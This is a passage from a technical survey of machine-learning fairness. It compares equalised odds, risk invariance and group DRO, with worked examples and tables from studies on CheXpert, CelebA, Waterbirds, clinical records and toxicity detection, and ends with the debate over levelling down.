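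$$P_t(x, y, a) = P(y)\,P_t(a \mid y)\,P(x \mid y, a)$$

Only the middle factor can change. The frequency of each label and the distribution of inputs within each of the four groups stay fixed. A model is risk-invariant if its expected loss, or risk, is the same on every distribution in this family. The definition comes from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021).

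### Why equalised odds keeps the risk constant

Let $R_{y,a}$ be the model's risk on the group with label $y$ and attribute $a$. Its overall risk is a weighted sum of the four group risks:

$$R_t = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\big[\,P_t(A=0 \mid y)\,R_{y,0} + P_t(A=1 \mid y)\,R_{y,1}\,\big]$$

If the model satisfies equalised odds, its predictions for each label have the same distribution for both attribute values, so $R_{y,0} = R_{y,1}$. Each bracket is then a weighted average of two equal numbers, so changing the weights doesn't change it, and the risk is the same across the family.

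When the loss depends on predicted probabilities, this proof needs more than equal true and false positive rates. Suppose a model gives every ill woman a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, but gives half of the ill men 0.6 and the other half 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds every ill patient, and the average prediction is 0.8 for both sexes. But the average cross-entropy loss is 0.22 for the women and 0.26 for the men, so the risk rises if more of the ill patients are men. Makar and D'Amour therefore require the whole distribution of predicted probabilities to match.

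If the loss is the error rate, the usual definition of equalised odds is enough, and the converse also holds. Because the link between label and attribute can change separately for each label, the error rate stays constant only if $R_{y,0} = R_{y,1}$ for both labels, which is equalised odds.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove the closely related result that the population's true and false positive rates stay constant as $P(a \mid y)$ varies if and only if equalised odds holds. When it fails, the largest possible change in either rate is the difference in that rate between the two attribute values. If every waterbird moved from water to land, the bird classifier's true positive rate would fall from 0.95 to 0.60, a change equal to its equalised-odds gap of 0.35.

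*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalised odds in training still satisfies it when the only change is in the share of positives within each attribute value. But the classifier's overall error rate can rise if the label it gets wrong more often becomes more common.

### The best risk-invariant model

A model that ignores its input is risk-invariant but useless, so Makar and D'Amour also look for the best risk-invariant model. They assume that some part of the input, $X^*$, carries all the information about the label and is unaffected by the attribute. In Waterbirds, this would be the bird without its background. The best risk-invariant model is then

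$$f^*(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X^*]$$

the probability of the label given $X^*$.

Makar and D'Amour write $P^\circ$ for the distribution in the family under which sex and pneumonia are independent. Sex gives no information about pneumonia there, so no model has a lower risk on $P^\circ$ than $f^*$. Any other risk-invariant model has the same risk on every distribution in the family as it has on $P^\circ$, so it can't have a lower risk than $f^*$ on any of them.

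This model satisfies equalised odds because $X^*$ depends only on pneumonia. $X^*$ has the same distribution for women and men among ill patients, and also among healthy patients.

But it usually violates demographic parity, as even a perfect predictor does when the label and the attribute are correlated. In the training data for the experiment described below, 79% of women and 5% of men have pneumonia, so the average prediction of $f^*$ is higher for women. Equalising the averages would mean discarding information about pneumonia or using sex to offset it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the same distinction for a network's internal representation. If the representation has the same distribution for every attribute value given the label, every prediction based on it satisfies equalised odds, but the representation's overall distribution can still differ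 between women and men.

Equalised odds still lowers accuracy on the training distribution. A rule that diagnosed pneumonia in every woman and in no man would be right 90% of the time in the same training data, but $f^*$ does not use this link between sex and pneumonia. If the link were reversed, the rule would be right only 10% of the time.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The label and the attribute cause the input, and neither causes the other.
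- The frequency of each label and the distribution of inputs within each group stay fixed.
- $X^*$ can be recovered exactly from the input. This is unlikely if the attribute changes how the label shows up. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions, which look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults.
- The training data include every combination of label and attribute that can occur later.

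The proof that equalised odds implies risk invariance uses only the second assumption. The causal diagram gives a reason to expect that assumption to hold, and the other assumptions are needed to identify and learn $f^*$.

### How the worst case differs from group DRO's

For each label, the worst distribution in the family puts every example in the attribute value with the higher risk. The worst-case risk is therefore

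$$\max_t R_t = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a R_{y,a}$$

whereas group DRO minimises $\max_{y,a} R_{y,a}$, a single maximum over all four groups. With waterbirds at 23% of the images, the bird classifier's worst-case error over the family is $0.23 \times 0.40 + 0.77 \times 0.21 = 0.25$. Its worst-group error is 0.40, because group DRO also allows for a test set that consists entirely of waterbirds.

The two objectives can select different models. Of the two earlier models that satisfy equalised odds, one has an error of 0.30 on positives and 0.05 on negatives, and the other has an error of 0.20 on both. If 30% of examples are positive, their worst-case errors over the family are 0.125 and 0.20, so the first model is better by this measure, but group DRO selects the second because its worst-group error is lower. Jung and colleagues' version of group DRO within each label is closer to the family's worst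 case, but it weights the labels equally instead of by their frequency.

Under Makar and D'Amour's assumptions, both objectives nevertheless lead to equalised odds. Any model's worst-case risk over the family is at least its risk on $P^\circ$, which is at least the risk of $f^*$ on $P^\circ$. Since $f^*$ has the same risk on every distribution in the family, it has the lowest worst-case risk.

A similar argument works for group DRO with cross-entropy loss, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. In a population where label and attribute are independent, the proportion of positives can be chosen so that the best model has the same average loss on positives and negatives. That model uses only $X^*$, so its loss is equal on all four groups. No model can have a lower worst-group loss, because it would then have a lower loss on this population than the best model. The group DRO solution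 therefore also satisfies equalised odds, and differs from $f^*$ only in how it balances errors on positives against errors on negatives.

Real networks can fail to find this solution because they learn from limited data, and real data may not meet the assumptions. Either problem could explain why group DRO barely changed the gap on CivilComments in Jung and colleagues' comparison.

### The chest X-ray experiment

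Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept only patients with a confident diagnosis of pneumonia and patients with no findings at all, because other lung conditions can look like pneumonia. This left 21,232 studies, of which they held out 30% for testing. They then removed some healthy women from the training data to create a strong link between sex and pneumonia. In the remaining training data, 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the ill patients were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men.

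They built six test sets in which these two 90% figures became 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. One network had standard training. The other three had an added penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The penalties compared the network's internal representations in different ways:

- **Conditional:** compares women with men separately among ill and healthy patients, which targets equalised odds directly.
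- **Marginal:** compares all women with all men, which targets demographic parity.
- **Weighted marginal:** makes the same comparison after reweighting the data to imitate $P^\circ$. Makar and colleagues designed this method for risk invariance.

The weights are $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$, which gives these values for the training proportions:

| Group | Share of training data | Weight | Share after weighting |
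|---|---|---|---|
| Ill women | 27% | 0.38 | 10% |
| Healthy women | 7% | 3.40 | 24% |
| Ill men | 3% | 6.60 | 20% |
| Healthy men | 63% | 0.73 | 46% |

After weighting, 30% of women and 30% of men have pneumonia, so sex no longer predicts it.

Makar and D'Amour measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The standard network had the highest AUROC on the training distribution, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link weakened and reversed. With the marginal penalty, the network relied on sex in the opposite direction. The conditional penalty reduced the network's reliance on sex but did not remove it. The weighted method did worse than the standard network and the conditional penalty on the training distribution, but better than both on the distributions that differed most from the training one.

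The results for equalised odds followed the same pattern. Makar and D'Amour measured the equalised odds gap as the difference in average predicted probability between women and men with the same label, and robustness as the range of the loss over the six test sets. The standard network did worst on both measures, and the weighted method beat the conditional penalty on both. The marginal penalty came closer to demographic parity than the weighted method but was less robust.

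Surprisingly, the penalty aimed directly at equalised odds was not the best at achieving it, probably because each comparison uses few examples. A training batch of 64 images has about 17 ill women and two ill men, so the estimated difference between them is very noisy. The weighted method compares about 22 women with 42 men, although it relies heavily on the few ill men with large weights. The conditional penalty's value on training data was also a poor guide to its value on test data. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking the penalty on validation data, and switching to the weighted method if the training and validation values differ a lot.

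The test sets cover only part of the family, because the link changes by the same amount for both labels. Suppose a network were somewhat worse on women's X-rays, whether or not the women were ill. As ill women became more common in the test sets, healthy women would become rarer, so the network's overall risk could stay the same. It could then look risk-invariant and still violate equalised odds. The tests are better at detecting a network that uses sex as a cue for pneumonia. They don't include group DRO. Resampling from one collection also keeps the distribution within each group fixed by design.

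### When the causal direction changes

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a stricter requirement, that a model be counterfactually invariant, meaning that changing the attribute, with all else the same, never changes its prediction. For example, replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's in a film review should not change the predicted star rating.

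Ordinary data don't contain both versions of the same review, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that are testable without them. The condition depends on how the data arise:

| Source of the data | Condition that an invariant model must meet |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal task | Equalised odds |
| Causal task, with a common cause behind the link | Demographic parity |
| Causal task, with a purely spurious link created by selecting the sample | Equalised odds |

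Helpfulness votes illustrate the second row. Suppose that people who review books are unusually positive, and that people who read those reviews are more willing to vote them helpful. A model that uses only the substance of a review can satisfy demographic parity if positive and negative reviews have equally good substance. But a positive review needs less substance to be voted helpful, because it is more likely to be about a book. The model's predictions will therefore differ between positive and negative reviews with the same label, which violates equalised odds.

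These conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but don't guarantee it. Veitch and colleagues tested them by adding conditional and marginal penalties to a language model, BERT. In one anti-causal task, they changed common words such as "the" to carry an artificial marker that was correlated with a review's score. Changing the marker altered the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. On another anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to irrelevant changes. On a causal task, predicting helpfulness, the marginal penalty made predictions more robust than the conditional one did.

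The experiment closest to group DRO used MultiNLI. The task is anti-causal because crowdworkers wrote each second sentence to fit a given label. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of average accuracy, whereas the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every example, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

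Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best counterfactually invariant model doesn't always have the best worst-case performance. It doesn't use any part of the input that the attribute affects, even a part that helps predict the label in every setting.

The more recent *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) tries to supply the missing versions of each text by prompting a language model to change the names and pronouns in a biography but not the content about the person's occupation. The method depends on how well the model can separate the two.

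### Shifts between clinical sites

A new hospital may have different patients, equipment and treatments, so the inputs within each group can also change. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two such cases in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*.

They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states. Its accuracy, counting a case as correct if the right condition was among its top three guesses, differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more or less common than among US patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed between the US and Colombian data for patients with the same condition, age and sex,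 which breaks the assumption that distributions within groups stay fixed.

The other model predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from general, surgical and trauma units, then tested it on patients from two cardiac units. Adjusting its outputs to satisfy equalised odds between age groups worked very well in the original units:

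| | Original units, before | Original units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy difference between age groups | 7% | 0.8% | about 7% | 11.4% |
| Equalised-odds gap | similar to the cardiac units | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The adjustment therefore made the model less fair in the cardiac units. Patients there had different medical histories and treatments, even after controlling for age and sex, so matching error rates in one set of units did not guarantee that they would match in the other. Group DRO's guarantee also does not necessarily hold when the patient population changes.

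Schrouff and colleagues used statistical tests to find which parts of the data had changed. Such tests can help rule out a guarantee, but with limited data they can miss a change, so finding none doesn't show that equalised odds will carry over.

### When balancing leaves the dependence in place

Even if the groups stay the same, balancing the training data doesn't always stop a model from using the attribute. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives sufficient conditions for balancing to work. They are that, in the balanced data, the part of the input unaffected by the attribute contains all the useful information about the label and is independent of the attribute given the label. Anti-causal tasks with a purely spurious link generally meet these conditions, but most causal tasks don't.

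Their experiments used handwritten digits with coloured noise as the spurious attribute, and Amazon reviews with artificial markers. All scores below are from test data without the spurious correlation.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, purely spurious colour | Original | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Digits, purely spurious colour | Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
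| Review helpfulness (causal) | Only labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
| Review helpfulness (causal) | Balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |
| Digits with another spurious attribute | Balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
| Digits, colour depends on label and attribute | Balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

"Balanced" means that the label and the attribute are independent in the training data. In the task with another spurious attribute, the position of a green cross in the image still correlates with the label after balancing.

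The last row covers a different problem, in which the noise has one colour if both the label and the attribute are 0, and another colour otherwise. Balancing makes the label and the attribute independent, but the label is still always 0 when the noise has the first colour. A penalty that enforces equalised odds helps here because, among examples with label 0, the colour reveals the attribute. In the task with the green cross, adding this penalty made results worse, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

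Balancing can also interfere with a penalty that would otherwise work. In the causal review task, the useful part of the text is independent of the attribute in the original data. Balancing label and attribute makes that part of the text dependent on the attribute, so a demographic-parity penalty removes useful information.

On CelebA, the model with the smallest equalised-odds gap had the lowest worst-group accuracy. Schrouff and colleagues tested these models on balanced data:

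| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| ERM, balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| ERM, balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Conditional MMD penalty, original data | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

The penalised model probably labels nearly everyone dark-haired, which makes its errors equal for men and women. Although its worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17 points, equalised odds clearly didn't make it robust. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute linked to hair colour is involved.

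### A claim of general equivalence

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, claims a much broader result, covering spurious correlations, class imbalance, subpopulation shift and unfairness. Mehta measures bias by the conditional mutual information $I(\hat Y; A \mid Y)$, which is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. Mehta's main theorem is that if a model has nearly the same bias on two problems whose inputs overlap enough, its worst-group accuracies on them are also close.

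A counterexample shows that this is false. Suppose a model classifies easy images correctly and hard ones incorrectly. In one data set 10% of the images in every group are hard, and in another 40% are. The model satisfies equalised odds on both, so its bias is zero on both. The inputs of the two data sets overlap by 70%. The model's worst-group accuracy is 90% on the first and 60% on the second, although the theorem implies no difference.

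The proof goes wrong at its first step, which uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on the worst group's error, although the inequality gives a lower bound. For example, a classifier that labels every bird in the Waterbirds training set a landbird has a worst-group error of 1, but Mehta's version of the inequality puts it at no more than about 0.24.

Mehta also gives a formula for the class imbalance that is equivalent to a spurious correlation of strength $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the difference in how often the attribute occurs with each label:

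$$r \approx \frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of positives to negatives among examples with the attribute. The formula follows from the definitions when the correlation is equally strong for both labels, and it doesn't predict how accurate any model will be. In the CheXpert training data, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the formula gives 3.9, which is the 27% who are ill women divided by the 7% who are healthy women.

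The reported experiments don't support the claim. Mehta counts two problems as equivalent if their worst-group accuracies are within 3 points, but marks pairs with observed differences of 3.7, 5.1 and 5.8 points as agreeing. The 5.1-point difference is for CelebA and CivilComments, yet in Mehta's baseline results the worst-group accuracies on these two data sets differ by at least 10 points for every method.

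## What happened when each criterion was enforced

Schrouff and colleagues' CelebA experiment used one label and one kind of penalty, and produced near-equal error rates across groups but very low worst-group accuracy. Other researchers have tested many more labels and methods, including some that train for the worst group.

### Fairness methods on CelebA

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise traits such as eyeglasses, grey hair and smiling. They applied published fairness methods with gender as the attribute, and compared each resulting network with an ordinary one trained with the same code. Their worst-group score is the lower of the network's accuracies for the two genders, because they define groups by the attribute alone. Their equalised-odds score adds the differences in true and false positive rates instead of taking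 the larger one. The table shows percentages averaged over 13 traits, first for the ordinary network and then for the fairness method.

| Method | Accuracy, worse-served gender | Higher true positive rate | Lower true positive rate | Summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the difference in true positive rates | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 16.5 → 5.1 |
| Added synthetic images | 90.1 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 16.5 → 12.0 |
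| Reweighting | 89.5 → 89.1 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 18.1 → 9.0 |
| Separate output layers for men and women | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 18.1 → 13.3 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5 → 88.1 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 18.1 → 21.5 |
| FairMixup | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 10.1 → 4.3 |

Adversarial training is designed to remove information about gender from the network's internal representation. FairMixup penalises changes in the average prediction between photographs of men, photographs of women and blends of the two.

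All six methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served gender, and five narrowed the gap. The penalty in the first row narrowed it by making the network miss more positives of both genders. The higher true positive rate fell by 17.8 points and the lower by 9.0. With FairMixup, the network found fewer than half of the positives for either gender.

The networks miss about a third of positives but are right more than 90% of the time overall, so the lower true positive rate is probably close to worst-group accuracy over four groups. Two of the methods improved that rate, reweighting by almost 3 points and separate output layers by 9. Overall accuracy still fell, presumably because false positives increased. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that fairness methods leave every group worse off. Their results support this for accuracy within each gender, but not for each kind of error.

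### Unfairness as a generalisation gap

Their explanation starts from a standard way of dividing a group's expected error on new data into three parts. Noise $N$ is the error that even the best prediction makes, because similar inputs can have different labels. Bias $B$ is the systematic error of the type of model, and variance $V$ is the extra error that comes from having trained on one particular sample. For groups $A$ and $B$, the difference in error is

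$$E_{\text{fair}} = \big|\,(N_A + B_A + V_A) - (N_B + B_B + V_B)\,\big|$$

In a small model, noise and bias make up most of the error. Both also appear in the training error, so a method that equalises training errors across groups will roughly equalise test errors. A large image network can fit every training photograph, which brings the bias close to zero. Zietlow and colleagues also set the noise to zero, because CelebA records only one label per image. The difference in test error between the groups is then about $|V_A - V_B|$, the difference in their variances, and variance appears only on new photographs.

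A fairness penalty computed on training data therefore has almost no effect. The penalty in the first row of the table is the squared difference between the average scores of positive men and positive women. If the network gives all of them a score of 0.99, the penalty is zero, even if the network misses many positives in new photographs. Group DRO has the same problem when every training loss is close to zero.

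Constant and random classifiers satisfy equalised odds, so the gaps can narrow when a network gets worse overall. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods make networks worse by adding noise to the gradients or by training on unsuitable synthetic images.

The zero-noise assumption is the weakest step. Recording a single label hides disagreement between annotators but doesn't remove it. Even if the network memorises the recorded label of an ambiguous photograph, it will still make errors on similar new ones. Some of what looks like variance may therefore be noise that more data can't reduce.

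The paper's own method tries to reduce the variance by adding training images. It takes a photograph and a few of its nearest neighbours with the same label in the internal space of an image generator. It picks a random point between them, generates an image from that point and gives it the same label. An adaptive version checks after each training step which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out data, and adds images only for that group.

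Zietlow and colleagues tested the adaptive version with two groups (men and women) and with four groups, one for each combination of label and gender. The averages here cover 32 traits.

| Groups | Training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10,000 | Ordinary | 89.4 | 85.7 | 33.6 |
| Two | 10,000 | Adaptive | 89.6 | 85.9 | 35.5 |
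| Four | 10,000 | Ordinary | 85.7 | 62.2 | 28.2 |
| Four | 10,000 | Adaptive | 84.9 | 64.4 | 19.8 |
| Four | 160,000 | Ordinary | 87.4 | 61.7 | 30.9 |
| Four | 160,000 | Adaptive | 85.8 | 68.1 | 19.3 |

The ordinary networks' results differ between two and four groups because each row shows the point in training with the highest worst-group accuracy, and that accuracy depends on how the groups are defined.

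With gender alone as the group, the method raised the worst accuracy slightly and widened the equalised-odds gap. With four groups, it raised worst-group accuracy and narrowed the gap a lot. On the full training set, generating images evenly for all groups had almost no effect (61.8% and a gap of 31.2), so the improvement came from concentrating on the worst group. The method therefore looks more like group reweighting than a way to reduce variance. These results are also good evidence that worst-group training can reduce equalised-odds gaps when the groups include the label.

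### Chest X-rays

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared methods for both criteria on two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which has 376,206 images from a Boston hospital. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding. The groups were attribute-only, based on ethnicity, sex or age. Four methods were designed for equalised odds, while group DRO, Just Train Twice and a method that reweights individual examples were designed to improve performance on the worst group. The main baseline was balanced ERM, which samples the attribute groups equally often.

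Three of the equalised-odds methods add a penalty to the loss, and Zhang and colleagues increased its strength step by step. With a strong penalty, the true positive rate became equal across ethnicities, as did the false positive rate. But AUROC fell sharply for every group, and no group improved on any overall measure of performance. Whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its true negative rate fell.

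The models' probabilities also became less reliable. A model is calibrated for a group if, among patients to whom it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% are positive. Suppose that a share $p$ of the group is positive, and that the average score is $s_1$ for positives and $s_0$ for negatives. In a calibrated model, the average score over the whole group equals $p$, so

$$p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0 = p, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{s_0}{1-s_1} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

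If the scores satisfy equalised odds, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the same for every group, and so is the left side of the second equation. In MIMIC-CXR, 35% of white patients' images and 44% of Black patients' images have the label "no finding". The right side is therefore 0.53 for white patients and 0.80 for Black patients, so an imperfect model can't be calibrated for both groups and also satisfy equalised odds.

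On this scale, worst-group methods did no harm, but neither group DRO nor any other method significantly outperformed balanced ERM on any measure. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the worst group's AUROC. This led to weak penalties for the equalised-odds methods, so the chosen versions hardly narrowed the gaps between groups. Enforcing equality visibly reduced performance only in the runs with stronger penalties.

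### Predictions from hospital records

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found much the same for worst-group training on medical records. One database, with 212,140 hospital patients, was used for three tasks: predicting death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. Two intensive-care databases were each used to predict death. The groups were attribute-only, defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The study measured AUROC, loss and calibration, but not equalised odds.

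ERM on all patients together was the best approach overall and for nearly every group. Separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and five versions of group DRO rarely improved on it. The exceptions were small. For example, balanced sampling made predictions of death better calibrated for Black patients.

Each age group's loss followed its death rate. About 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted only these rates would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.04 on the younger group and 0.17 on the older one. Yet the ERM model ranked patients equally poorly in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.73 in each. Group DRO would treat the older group as far worse off, mainly because more of its patients die.

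One version of group DRO subtracts this baseline loss from each group's loss. When the groups were based on age, every version performed worse than ERM, particularly for younger patients. This version fell short by the least, and the one that chose the worst group by AUROC fell short by the most. Using a measure that better reflects how well the model works for each group therefore doesn't necessarily improve training.

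### Why these results differ from Waterbirds

Unlike the Waterbirds groups, the clinical groups mix the two outcomes, so a group's accuracy can hide errors on the rarer one. A model could miss all of the roughly 170 deaths among the 24,638 hospital patients aged 18 to 29 and still classify 99.3% of the group correctly. The change from two groups to four on CelebA suggests that whether groups mix outcomes matters a great deal.

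The shortcuts are also weaker than in Waterbirds, where the background almost determines the label. In MIMIC-CXR, 37% of men's images and 43% of women's have no finding. "Some finding" is the more common label for both sexes, so knowing a patient's sex would not change the best guess. Makar and D'Amour had to remove many healthy women from CheXpert to create a strong link between sex and disease. Age is a better candidate for a shortcut, since 63% of images of patients aged 18 to 40 have no finding, compared with 23% for those over 80.

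Many of the labels are also wrong. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist on their team check 1,200 reports that the program had marked "no finding", and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst, and didn't differ significantly between sexes or ethnicities. Reweighting can't correct wrong labels, and if the test labels are also wrong, some of the measured gap between age groups may not be real.

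### Experiments in which both improved

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. In some studies, better worst-case performance also improved equalised odds, while in others it left differences between groups unchanged. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) applied invariant risk minimisation to toxic comments. This method looks for features from which the same classifier works best in every training environment. It outperformed ERM in both accuracy on new environments and group fairness, even though the features it learned probably still weren't what makes a comment toxic.

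Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, combine the two criteria. In each training batch, their method looks at all age, sex and race groups together. Among ill patients, it finds the group with the lowest average predicted probability, and among healthy patients, the group with the highest. It then adds a penalty for each. The penalty for ill patients is the following quantity, when it is above zero:

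$$\log \sum_{i:\,y_i = 0} e^{\ell_i} \;+\; \log \sum_{i:\,y_i = 1,\ i \in g} e^{-\ell_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for patient $i$ before conversion to a probability, and $g$ is the worst group of ill patients. The first term smoothly approximates the highest score among healthy patients, and the second smoothly approximates minus the lowest score in group $g$. The penalty is therefore large when healthy patients score higher than ill patients in group $g$.

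Despite the method's name, this formula does not compare one group's error rate with another's. Making the better-served groups worse ("levelling down") would therefore not reduce the penalty. The method is a worst-group method that identifies the worst group separately for ill and healthy patients.

Kurian and colleagues tested it on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and on 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images. Their measure of disparity uses ratios instead of differences:

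$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

The table gives the average of this measure over age, race and sex, and the change in AUROC from ERM.

| Method | Disparity, glaucoma | AUROC change | Disparity, X-rays | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.354 | | 0.254 | |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
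| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Kurian and colleagues' method | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

Kurian and colleagues found that group DRO lowered the disparity on X-rays by more than a third with very little loss of AUROC. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who compared group DRO with balanced ERM. Kurian and colleagues did not test balanced ERM, which might have achieved the same reduction.

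The ratios can be misleading, because adding ten false alarms per hundred healthy patients in both groups would reduce the measured disparity. For example, false positive rates of 5% and 10% would rise to 15% and 20%, and their ratio would go from 0.5 to 0.75. Kurian and colleagues don't report each group's accuracy, so their results can't show how much the worst group gained.

In *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that near-equality can be reached with little loss of performance. They trained 960 models to detect either cancer in skin images, with gender as the attribute, or glaucoma in eye scans, with race as the attribute. Some models used only an equalised-odds penalty, while others also penalised differences between groups in how much each internal feature contributes to the score. For example, one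 feature could raise women's average score relative to men's and another could lower it by the same amount, so that the groups differ in each feature's contribution but not in their average score.

For the skin images, the best combination had an equalised-odds gap of 3.7 points and a balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates) of 82.1%. The best equalised-odds penalty alone had a gap of 5.5 points and a balanced accuracy of 82.3%. All the selected models had to be within one point of ERM's best balanced accuracy.

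A group's true positive and true negative rates can't be further below the overall rates than the gap, so each group's balanced accuracy is at least $82.1 - 3.7 = 78.4\%$. The model therefore didn't reach equality by performing badly for every group. However, Özbulak and colleagues selected these models and their decision thresholds on the test data, so the results show what the models could achieve with ideal selection. A separate comparison at a fixed threshold also favoured the combined penalties.

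Enforcing equalised odds can appear to reduce worst-group performance much more under one accuracy measure than another. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adjusted classifiers' thresholds to satisfy equalised odds, then measured performance on the worst-performing combination of demographic attributes. On average, worst-group accuracy fell by 13.3 points, while worst-group balanced accuracy fell by only 3.2.

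Most of the difference came from moving the thresholds. Suppose 10% of a group is positive, and a new threshold raises the true positive rate from 40% to 75% but lowers the true negative rate from 98% to 80%. Accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, while balanced accuracy rises from 69% to 78%.

Group DRO can also level down. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), ERM had a calibration error of 0.010 on comments that mentioned none of eight identities. Group DRO removed the difference in calibration between these comments and those about each identity, but it raised the error on the comments that mentioned none to 0.118, so its probabilities were about equally unreliable for all the groups.

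Models trained with group DRO or reweighting also got better at ranking harmless comments that mention an identity below toxic comments that don't, but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention an identity above harmless comments that don't. They got no better or worse at ranking comments about the same identity. The models had mostly lowered the scores of comments that mention an identity, without becoming better at recognising toxicity in them.

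### The case against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that equality alone is rarely a good enough reason to make a classifier worse for anyone. Russell also worked on the CelebA study. Their main example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developers first lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When further false alarms become unacceptable, a gap remains. The developers can still close it by missing more cancers in white patients, but that doesn't help any Black patient.

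Developers may make a classifier worse for one group without intending to, because they usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness criterion. Changing its least confident decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose the classifier finds 60% of cancers in one group and 80% in the other. Raising the lower rate to 80% means flagging many people who are probably healthy. Overall accuracy falls less if the classifier flags a few more people in the first group and a few fewer in the second, so that the rates meet in between. Overall accuracy and the gap between groups, which are commonly reported, don't show which group got worse results.

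The most direct objection to levelling down is that a missed cancer harms the patient whatever happens to other people. Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that levelling down can stigmatise the people it is supposed to help and damage solidarity between groups. They add that most theories of justice reject it. Only strict egalitarians, who value equality above all else, would accept it for its own sake.

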